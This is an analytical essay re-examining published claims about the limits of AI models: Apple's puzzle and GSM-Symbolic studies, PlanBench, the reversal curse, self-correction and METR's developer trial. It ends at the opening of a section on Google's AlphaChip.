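*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment on the paper, argues that the results mainly reflected the design of the experiment. Lawsen objects that long Tower of Hanoi solutions may not fit within the output limit, that some River Crossing puzzles have no solution, and that models succeed at the Tower of Hanoi if they may answer with a program. Lawsen had the idea and ran the tests, but credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

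It also criticises the Blocks World prompt, which asked for the shortest solution although the checking program accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instructions was therefore attempting a much harder task than the one Apple scored.

For the test with programs, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a function that prints the solution for 15 disks. The comment reports "very high accuracy" with answers of under 5,000 tokens, but gives no accuracy figures. Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics.

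Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed on much smaller puzzles in Apple's experiment, so the result shows that the format of the answer matters, but not that the model can carry out the moves itself. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a model could write the function from memory. The models probably knew the algorithm already, which would also explain why supplying it made no difference in Apple's test.

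Whether a program counts as success depends on the task. A customer who wants a correct list of moves can get one by running the program, but a researcher learns little from it about whether a model can keep track of hundreds of dependent steps. Later evidence confirms that tools make a large difference. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on 44 kinds of automatically generated problem, including the Tower of Hanoi, and reports that overall accuracy without tools was 16.81% lower for GPT-5 and 43.95% lower for the small GPT-5-nano.

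### Were the answers too long?

Readers can test the objection about output length with arithmetic. Lawsen estimates that a model needs about 10 tokens to write each move in the format Apple requested.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the full list | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
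| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

The objection is therefore right for 13 disks or more, where no model could have listed every move, but wrong for eight disks, where the list takes up only 4% of the limit. This conclusion does not depend much on the estimate of 10 tokens a move. Srivastava and colleagues use 12, which brings the list for eight disks to 3,060 tokens, and the longest list that fits within the limit is still the one for 12 disks.

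A model's reasoning also counts towards the limit. If a model writes the whole list once while reasoning and again in its answer, the solution for 11 disks fits but the solution for 12 does not. Eight disks would exceed the limit only if the model used more than about 250 tokens per move. That did not happen, since Shojaee and colleagues observed that the models were well below the limit when they failed.

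An earlier version of Lawsen's comment assumed that models rewrite the complete list of moves at every step of their reasoning. Token use would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and models would reach the token limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Readers pointed out that models do not do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. In the revised version, Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and proposes that models choose to stop early, citing a Hanoi answer posted on Twitter in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long".

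Some answers may have ended that way. But a model that only stops early should make no mistakes in the moves it does write, and Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found wrong moves. In a revised version of their paper, they report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 50, about a fifth of the way through.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the objection in July 2025 in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the position it had reached, so that no single answer was long. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

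This shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro, another leading model of the same period, had a similar weakness, and that shorter answers did not fix it. It was not strictly a replication, because Apple had not tested that model.

### How small errors produce a collapse

A sudden fall in accuracy need not mean that a model's reasoning suddenly breaks down. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with N disks is

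p^(2^N − 1).

If the model makes each move correctly with probability p = 0.997, it solves the five-disk puzzle 91% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 46% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle 5% of the time. The success rate falls, even though the model is equally reliable on every move, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Asking for a few moves at a time does not remove this problem, because the model still has to make all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle correctly.

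Compounding errors explain only part of what Apple saw. With a constant error rate, the first mistake would come at about the same point however many disks there were. Shojaee and colleagues found that models sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, so their reliability also changed with the size of the puzzle. Compounding errors also don't explain why the models' reasoning became shorter.

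### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

The objection about River Crossing is correct. A three-seat boat can take at most five pairs across, while a boat with four or more seats can take any number. Apple used a three-seat boat for its larger puzzles, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, and a score of zero on them is not evidence about the models' abilities. Lawsen also claims that models scored zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles had no solution, but shows no answers in which a model did so.

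Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved those with a two-seat boat, including the three-pair puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed. It also solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat had four seats. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat.

The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because with four seats one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other 99 across one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings that all follow the same pattern. Five pairs in a three-seat boat need far fewer crossings, but very few sequences work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and Apple's chart of accuracy against the number of pairs would have been misleading for this puzzle even if every instance had been solvable.

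### Apple's revised version

Shojaee and colleagues made several changes that answer their critics. The Blocks World prompt now allows any valid sequence of moves instead of requiring the shortest one. They also gave models an algorithm for Checker Jumping, as they had for the Tower of Hanoi, and again saw little improvement. The Checker Jumping test is weaker because its algorithm consists of trying moves and backtracking when they fail, so the model still has to search for a solution.

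Another experiment tested whether randomness caused the collapse. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so a long answer could go wrong even if the model rated the right move as most likely. When the researchers turned this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, it did slightly worse. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% with randomness on, so randomness was not the main cause.

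The revised version still attributes the failures to "fundamental limitations" in models' ability to apply a procedure consistently. The new experiments rule out some simple explanations for why the tested models failed, but they cannot show that a later model or a different scaffold would also fail.

### Tests published in 2026

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. It tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Like Apple's paper, it reports that accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the task. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

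They interpret an abrupt fall in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually. But their own paper gives the formula for compounding errors, which predicts a steep fall in the Tower of Hanoi for any solver that makes occasional mistakes. Where the fall occurs matters more than its shape. A puzzle with 12 disks takes about 16 times as many moves as one with eight, so a model that fails at 12 has a much higher limit than one that fails at eight, even if the two curves have the same shape.

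In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried to find out which part of the task models get wrong. They gave models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so the models only had to carry it out. In one set-up, a scaffold split the puzzle into single moves. Each request contained the strategy and the current position, and the model returned one move and the resulting position.

In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini then got any given step wrong at most 8% of the time, for puzzles of up to 12 disks. Voting can correct errors of this kind. Suppose that the model answers repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead, and that it is wrong 8% of the time, always in the same way. The wrong answer then wins with probability

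1 / (1 + (0.92/0.08)³),

or about 1 in 1,500. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used a similar method to complete a Tower of Hanoi task of about a million moves, equivalent to 20 disks, without an error.

Voting works less well in Checker Jumping, because the models make the same mistake repeatedly on a few hard steps. If a model is wrong 60% of the time on such a step, the same voting rule raises the chance of a wrong result to 77%. Many of these errors were copying mistakes. For example, o4-mini sometimes left out a checker when it had to write out a long row of identical red ones.

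Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by having the models predict several moves ahead and by combining overlapping predictions. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour (195 moves) in 76% of runs. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run with 13 to 16 checkers and in 80% of runs with 17 (323 moves), although each 17-checker solution took about 43.5 million tokens.

These successes do not contradict Apple's measurements, since the scaffold kept track of the position and counted the votes. But they weaken the larger conclusion, because the models could carry out a long procedure if something else managed the sequence. One of these models, o4-mini, was already available in June 2025. Neither 2026 study covers GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how large a puzzle those models can solve in a single answer.

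### What the title and the press added

Apple's researchers tested whether particular models could write out correct solutions to four puzzles. The paper's title suggests something broader, that the models only appear to think. The researchers concluded more cautiously that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and they acknowledged that puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

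Some reports dropped these qualifications. Tangermann, in *Puzzled by Puzzles*, called the paper "damning" and wrote that models including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini were stumped by "even the simplest of puzzles". The models did well on the smallest puzzles, and Apple had tested neither o3 nor Gemini. ITPro also listed o3 and Gemini, along with o1, in describing the findings. Apple's paper mentions all three in its introduction as examples of reasoning models, which may explain the mistake. TechSpot's *AI flunks logic test* said that most models were "rehashing patterns", which is one possible explanation of the failures, but the experiment didn't establish it.

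The Decoder was more careful about the July study. It reported that the Spanish team largely confirmed Apple's observations but disputed the interpretation.

Gary Marcus did much to publicize the paper. His article *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented it as support for his own criticism of language models and that of the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who had reported similar problems in o1. Marcus also wrote an opinion piece about it for the Guardian. Simon Willison replied that reasoning models were useful to him whether or not they could solve the Tower of Hanoi. The two were partly arguing about different questions, because Marcus was mainly disputing claims that human-level AI was close.

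### Whether Apple had a motive

In 2025, many observers thought Apple was behind its competitors in AI, and every model in the experiment came from another company. Apple could therefore have gained from a paper that made those models look weak. There is no public evidence that this incentive affected the choice of puzzles, the results or the decision to publish. Common academic incentives could explain the paper equally well. Four of its six authors had already published GSM-Symbolic, an earlier Apple paper on the limits of mathematical reasoning in language models, so they had a scientific reputation to defend on the subject. The first author did the work as an intern.

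Commercial interests alone do not explain the later work well. Pushkin and Abbé, who found ways around some of the failures, are affiliated with both Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues disclosed funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and said the funder had no role in the research. Their results favored Gemini on River Crossing but confirmed its failure on the Tower of Hanoi.

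The episode also shows that you can't predict whether a paper will overclaim or underclaim just from knowing it came from industry. Google DeepMind reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, while Apple published research on weaknesses in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A company's market position and its researchers' interests may matter more than whether the paper came from industry.

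### Verdicts on each part of the claim

None of the later studies described here repeated the Blocks World test, so that part of the claim remains unchecked. The others receive these verdicts:

| Part of the claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy collapses as puzzles grow, if a model must write out every move without tools | Still true in tests up to April 2026 | Utsho and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models, though the size at which it occurs may have changed |
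| Models fail River Crossing with six or more pairs | Wrong when made | The puzzles had no solution, so there was no failure to measure |
| Models fail River Crossing with three pairs | True of the tested system but stated too broadly | Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same period, solved it |
| Models cannot reliably carry out an algorithm they are given | True of the tested system but stated too broadly | o4-mini, from the same period, could do so with a scaffold |
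| Models reason less near the point of collapse because of an inherent limit | True of the tested system but stated too broadly | Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote less when working alone, but two copies in dialogue wrote more as the puzzles got harder |
| Models cannot solve the Tower of Hanoi beyond a certain size by any method | Wrong when made | Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write a program that solved it; this wording comes from the broadest readings of the paper, not from Apple's researchers |

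## Other limitation claims put to the test again

Apple's puzzle paper drew a rebuttal within days, but most claims that AI cannot do something go untested for much longer. Five other well-known claims came from Apple, a university group, a mixed team of academic and non-profit researchers, Google DeepMind and METR. Later work has made some of them outdated and narrowed others, but parts still hold.

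### GSM-Symbolic and altered school mathematics

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024) tested 25 language models on altered versions of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Most of the researchers worked at Apple, and all the models came from other companies. Apple therefore had the same possible motive as with the puzzle paper, and there is equally little evidence that this motive affected the work.

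The researchers turned 100 problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. A model that had memorised the published problems should do worse on the new versions. They also made a set of problems with an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five from the total.

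| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o's score barely changed when the problems had new numbers, while the extra clause sharply lowered every model's score. Longer problems were not hard for every model. With up to two more relevant conditions, Gemma2-9b-it fell to 41.8%, but o1-preview scored 94.0%.

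To explain the drops, the Apple paper's abstract hypothesizes that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning". Later papers have cited this as a finding. The abstract of *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) says the Apple team concluded it, although the introduction correctly calls it a hypothesis. The Apple paper encourages the stronger reading by repeatedly treating the drops as signs of pattern matching in its main text.

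Statistical criticism began within a month. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov compared each model's scores on the original and renumbered problems. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. The combined results were weak evidence of a decline.

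A real drop can still produce a non-significant result. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so this method would miss a true drop of five points more often than not. The critics' other objection, that larger numbers cause more arithmetic errors, is more damaging. In the one template Apple printed in full, the total number of toys ranges from 100 to 500, compared with 62 in the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with Apple's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template. For a Llama model, the difference was only 0.8 points.

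In a revised version, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a problem will solve it again when only the names change, so a model's answers should not vary by chance. The models' scores did vary when only the names changed, and larger numbers in the problems cannot explain that variation. But under the researchers' standard, every careless slip counts as evidence against reasoning. They acknowledge that people's answers vary too, but think the variation is very small.

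Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that allows some problems to be harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change. About one in 20 would do so by chance, so the effect is probably real for several of them. They also confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers, and after they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. For five of the eight, the effect disappeared under all four alternative prompts. Just two models showed a change that they could explain only by patterns learned in training.

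The claim that new numbers lower scores was therefore true of some tested models but stated too broadly. GPT-4o was already an exception in Apple's own results.

The drop in accuracy from adding an irrelevant clause, by contrast, was statistically significant for all 25 models. Apple never released those problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting clause for each of 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy on these much as the 2024 models had. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and accepted only 117. Accuracy on those 117 fell by no more than two points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

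Many of the rejected clauses were ambiguous. If a problem gives a price and adds that the item was on sale for €12 last month, a solver might reasonably wonder which price to use. GPT-4o was in Apple's original test, so its result here is close to a replication. That result suggests that much of the 2024 drop came from models trying to make sense of confusing questions.

The rebuilt test also has weaknesses. It has 117 problems, so it could miss a small drop, and clauses that one AI model easily recognises as irrelevant may be easy for others too. A second AI judge accepted 36% of the clauses, where the first accepted 12%, but the drop on its selection was again indistinguishable from zero. Ambiguity doesn't explain every failure that Apple published. In one problem, the shopper pays today's prices and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, but o1-preview calculated last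 year's bill.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates the effect of the clause's meaning from the effect of its presence. Its neutral clauses contained the same numbers as the misleading ones but had no bearing on the calculation. When models reasoned step by step, the neutral clauses lowered accuracy by 5.2 points and the misleading ones by about twice as much. Neutral clauses without numbers had no detectable effect. The models were reacting to what the clause seemed to imply, which is consistent with either a reasonable misreading or a real mistake.

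Irrelevant information still hurts some current models, depending on their reasoning setting. *QMFOL* (2026) tested models on logic problems with up to 20 irrelevant statements. GPT-5.4's score fell from 98.1% to 96.4% with reasoning set to high, but from 68.1% to 54.7% with reasoning off. Small models do much worse. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that irrelevant information cut one three-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics in Bangla from 53.7% to 13.0%, and that even models specialised in reasoning lost 14 to 20 points.

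The claim about distraction still holds for small models and for larger ones that answer without reasoning, but it is mostly outdated for the best models. Apple's explanation was never established. The first statistical check took a month, but the check on the clauses took about 17 months, partly because outsiders had to rebuild the data.

### PlanBench and the claim that language models cannot plan

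Planning, in computer science, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has argued since 2022 that language models cannot do this. The group sells no AI model. Its funding came mainly from American military research agencies, and it also received a faculty award from the bank JP Morgan. The group had a scientific interest in the question, because it promotes a method called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes plans and a separate program checks them. If models could plan reliably alone, there would be less need for the checker.

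*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the test that made the claim famous. In its main task, Blocksworld, a model must plan how a single hand can rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A program checks whether the plan is legal and reaches the goal. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 problems with three to five blocks, and an older OpenAI model solved 6.8%.

The group also built an obscured version, Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of actions and relations with misleading words. The underlying problem stays the same, and the change doesn't affect a classical planner (a program written specifically for planning). GPT-4's success rate fell to 4.3%. This is good evidence that the model relied heavily on familiar words, and much better evidence than a low score on the plain version would be.

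The group's wording grew stronger. The abstract of *PlanBench* reports that performance "falls quite short". Two years later, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". Yet a table in that paper shows Claude 3 Opus solving 59.3% of the plain Blocksworld problems. "Cannot" makes sense only if planning means a general ability that still works when the names in a problem are changed. A reader who saw only the title would have expected a much lower number.

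Other researchers then cited the work to support even broader claims. Mirzadeh and colleagues listed the group's 2022 paper, which tested GPT-3-era models, among the evidence that the reasoning of language models in general is fragile.

#### What reasoning models changed

The group re-tested its own claim unusually fast. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) ran OpenAI's o1-preview on the benchmark within about a week of its release in September 2024. The model solved 97.8% of the plain problems, compared with 62.6% for the best ordinary language model. On Mystery Blocksworld it solved 52.8%, while no ordinary model had reached 5%. The researchers suspected that the misleading words might have leaked into the model's training data, so they made another version with random strings, of which it still solved 37.3%.

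OpenAI's o1-preview also had clear limits. It solved 23.6% of 110 problems that needed at least 20 moves. When the goal was impossible, it recognised this in only 27% of cases and produced a complete but useless plan in 54%. It cost $42 per hundred problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. A classical planner solved every problem in the benchmark, taking about a quarter of a second for each.

The group called o1 a "large reasoning model" and treated it as a new kind of system, so the group's older statement about language models could remain formally true. That is fair if the statement was meant as a claim about a particular way of producing text, but it failed as a forecast for customers or programmers, who mostly want to know what the next release can do. A follow-up paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), showed that adding an external checker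 improved o1's results further and guaranteed that any plan the combined system returned was correct.

Progress on harder problems took longer. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) found that the two best models it tested, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, each solved 63.4% of tasks across several kinds of planning problems.

The broadest re-test is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), who have since added newer models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight categories taken from an international planning competition. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, whereas *PlanBench* had at most five. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan.

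| System | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Solved with all names obscured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

The right-hand column matters most, because the group's strongest evidence came from tasks with obscured names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when random strings replaced every name. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight categories from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on solutions from its training. But in the four categories it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total.

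Newer models also do well on *PlanBench* itself. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without help, averaged about 97% on four of the benchmark's task sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%.

Some limits remain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of 45 planetary rover tasks, while one classical planner solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a solution, and they note that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. Language models also use far more computing power than classical planners and cannot guarantee a correct answer.

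Models also struggle with long plans. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) tests models on planning routes through a grid with obstacles, and estimates the plan length at which each model succeeds half the time. That length was about 30 actions for Kimi-K2.5, 23 to 25 for Claude models and 9 for GPT-5.4. Corrêa and colleagues saw valid plans of several hundred steps, but many of those tasks allow a repeated routine, such as first putting every block on the table. As with Apple's puzzles, the number of steps alone doesn't reliably show how hard a task is.

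The original measurements were right, but the claim about performance is now outdated. A model nearly solved the plain problems after 27 months, and one rivaled classical planners on much harder tasks after more than three years. The claim that a language model alone offers no guarantee still holds.

Studies in this literature keep testing old models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, among others. Its best result without interaction was 77.5% of 40 solvable tasks, which is a poor guide to the state of AI planning in late 2026.

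### The reversal curse

In September 2023, *The Reversal Curse*, by Berglund and colleagues, reported that language models often fail to answer questions that reverse a fact they can state. For example, a model might name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The seven authors came from universities, the non-profit Apollo Research and a British government taskforce, and none was selling a model. They had the usual academic interest in a striking result, and its name helped it spread.

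Researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and it named the parent 79% of the time. When they asked for the child in those pairs instead, it was right 33% of the time. Web pages mention a film star far more often than the star's mother, so this difference alone could reflect how often each name appears. A more careful experiment used invented people. The researchers trained models further on sentences such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models almost never answered these reversed questions correctly, and the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

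The usual explanation starts from how these models learn. Training on "A is B" raises the probability that the model writes B after A. Answering the reversed question requires a high probability of A after B. Under Bayes' rule the two are linked,

P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B),

so a learner with consistent beliefs would update both together. A language model has no mechanism that enforces this consistency, and the training step changes only its predictions for text in the order it read.

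This explanation predicts that the order of the training text matters, and later experiments support this. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on artificial biographies could not identify a person from the details unless the training text sometimes put the details before the name. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions.

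The failure occurs when models recall facts from training. If the sentence "A is B" is in the prompt, models can usually work out the reverse, because they can read both names at once. The first version of the abstract called the result a basic failure of logical deduction. A later version dropped that phrase and added that models can deduce the reverse from the prompt. By then the broader interpretation had spread. Gary Marcus, for example, had written within days of the paper's publication that it seriously undermined large language models.

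Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same division in a 2025 re-test. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the invented facts either through further training or in the prompt. The model answered reversed questions almost perfectly when the facts were in the prompt, but very poorly after ordinary training. Adding the model's own restatements of the facts to the training data largely closed the gap.

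The narrow claim therefore held on a newer model almost two years later, making it the most durable of the five. Users of a current model may not see many such failures, because a developer can add reversed statements to the training data and a model with a search tool can look up the name. The broader claim that language models cannot reason from "A is B" to "B is A" was wrong when made, because they could already do so when "A is B" was in the prompt.

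### Self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, reports a negative finding from industry. It appeared in October 2023, before the stricter publication rules that DeepMind scientists later described. The main experiments used OpenAI's models, so the results did not reflect badly on a Google product. But they cast doubt on self-correction, a technique the whole industry hoped would work, and some of the earlier research the paper criticised had reported success with it.

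"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" reports tests in which a model solved a problem, reviewed its own answer and then answered again, with no outside help. On a sample of GSM8K math problems, GPT-4 scored 95.5% at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell slightly, from 75.9% to 74.7% after two reviews. Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3%.

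Simple arithmetic shows why the answer key makes such a difference. Suppose that a model's first answers are right with probability a, that a review fixes a wrong answer with probability f, and that it spoils a right answer with probability s. Accuracy after the review is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f,

which is an improvement only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a). For a model that starts at 95.5%, f must be more than 21 times s. The answer key sets s to zero, so the score cannot fall. A model that reviews its work fairly well can thus still lose accuracy if it was nearly always right to begin with.

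Kambhampati's group independently found the same problem. It asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. The group reported that letting the model criticise its own solutions made the results worse, because the model failed to recognise correct ones and replaced them. The group concluded that language models "cannot improve by self-critiquing", without the "yet" in the DeepMind title. That word limited DeepMind's claim to current systems, which turned out to be a sensible precaution.

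Google DeepMind also produced an early counterexample. In September 2024, 11 months after the first paper, Kumar and colleagues described a way to use reinforcement learning to train a model to revise its answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the original model's second answers were 11.2 points less accurate than its first. After the training, its second answers were 4.4 points more accurate than its first, a modest gain made without an answer key at the time of use.

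*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that self-criticism improves plans in Blocksworld, including a version with deceptive names. Kambhampati's group had found self-criticism useless on this kind of task. Older models still gain little. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* reports that in the October 2026 planning tests, Self-Refine, a standard self-criticism method, never beat a direct answer by more than five points.

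The claim was true of the models and prompts that Huang and colleagues tested, but it is now outdated as a statement about language models in general. Their criticism of earlier experiments still holds, because a study that uses the answer key to decide when a model should stop overstates what the model can do alone.

### METR's trial of experienced programmers

In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial of whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. METR is a non-profit that studies whether AI could speed up AI research, so it had reason to want an accurate figure, though an unexpected result would also bring it attention.

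Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer).

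The gap between what developers believed and what was measured may be the more important result. Many company claims about productivity rely on what users report, and the developers in this study were wrong even about the direction of the effect. Random assignment makes it hard to explain the slowdown by developers choosing AI for harder tasks.

METR stated that its study did not rule out that AI already sped up most developers or soon would. The participants knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects had high standards for code. Many people nevertheless cited the result, which came from 16 developers using the tools of early 2025, as proof that AI makes programmers slower in general.

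METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI than without it (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable and thought the true speed-up was probably larger.

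Its reason was that the trial had become difficult to run. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without it. If people withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the remaining tasks make AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

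METR's explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because nobody measured the missing tasks. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is also weak evidence of a speed-up, since the first trial showed that developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed. The estimates for the returning developers are more informative. Those estimates moved from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up in about a year, although newer tools, more practice and a different selection of tasks could each have contributed.

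The slowdown was probably real for the people and tools in the first trial, but METR's later evidence suggests the finding is outdated. The correction took about seven months. It came from the group that had made the original claim, as did the correction on planning and, in part, the one on self-correction.

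## Google's AlphaChip and the dispute over replicating it

METR and the Arizona State planning group re-tested their own claims in public, but Google's claim to have automated part of chip design has not been resolved this way. In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their AI could lay out parts of a computer chip in under six hours, with results as good as those of human experts or better. Google has since used the method, now called AlphaChip, in several generations of its own chips. But academics who ran the method on public designs found that older software usually did better.

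### Arranging the parts of a chip

A block, or section of a modern chip, can contain hundreds of macros and millions of standard cells. Macros are large components, mostly memory units, and standard cells are tiny ones that carry out the logic. Deciding where the large components go is called floorplanning, and macro placement is the step that sets each macro's position. Bad positions make wires long or crowded, which wastes power and delays signals.

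Engineers cannot measure a layout properly until other software has placed the standard cells and routed every wire. Placement programs therefore work with estimates. To estimate the length of wire that connects a group of points, most programs draw the smallest rectangle around the points and add its width and height:

length ≈ (max x − min x) + (max y − min y).

Points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5) thus need about 3 + 5 = 8 units of wire. AlphaChip combines wire length W, component density D and wire congestion G into a single "proxy cost", where lower is better. Academics later weighted these as W + 0.5D + 0.5G, partly on the advice of Google engineers.

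AlphaChip learns by reinforcement learning, and places one macro at a time:

- **State:** the circuit's connections, the macros already on the chip and the macro to place next.
- **Action:** a choice of grid cell for that macro.
- **Reward:** the negative of the proxy cost, which the program calculates once all the macros are in place and it has roughly positioned clusters of standard cells.

The reward comes only at the end, so the program needs many attempts to learn which early choices were good. Google addressed this with pre-training, in which AlphaChip trains on earlier chip blocks before it starts on a new one. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares this to how human experts improve with experience. For the *Nature* results, the researchers pre-trained on 20 blocks for 48 hours, and the six-hour figure does not include that time.

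### The results in *Nature*

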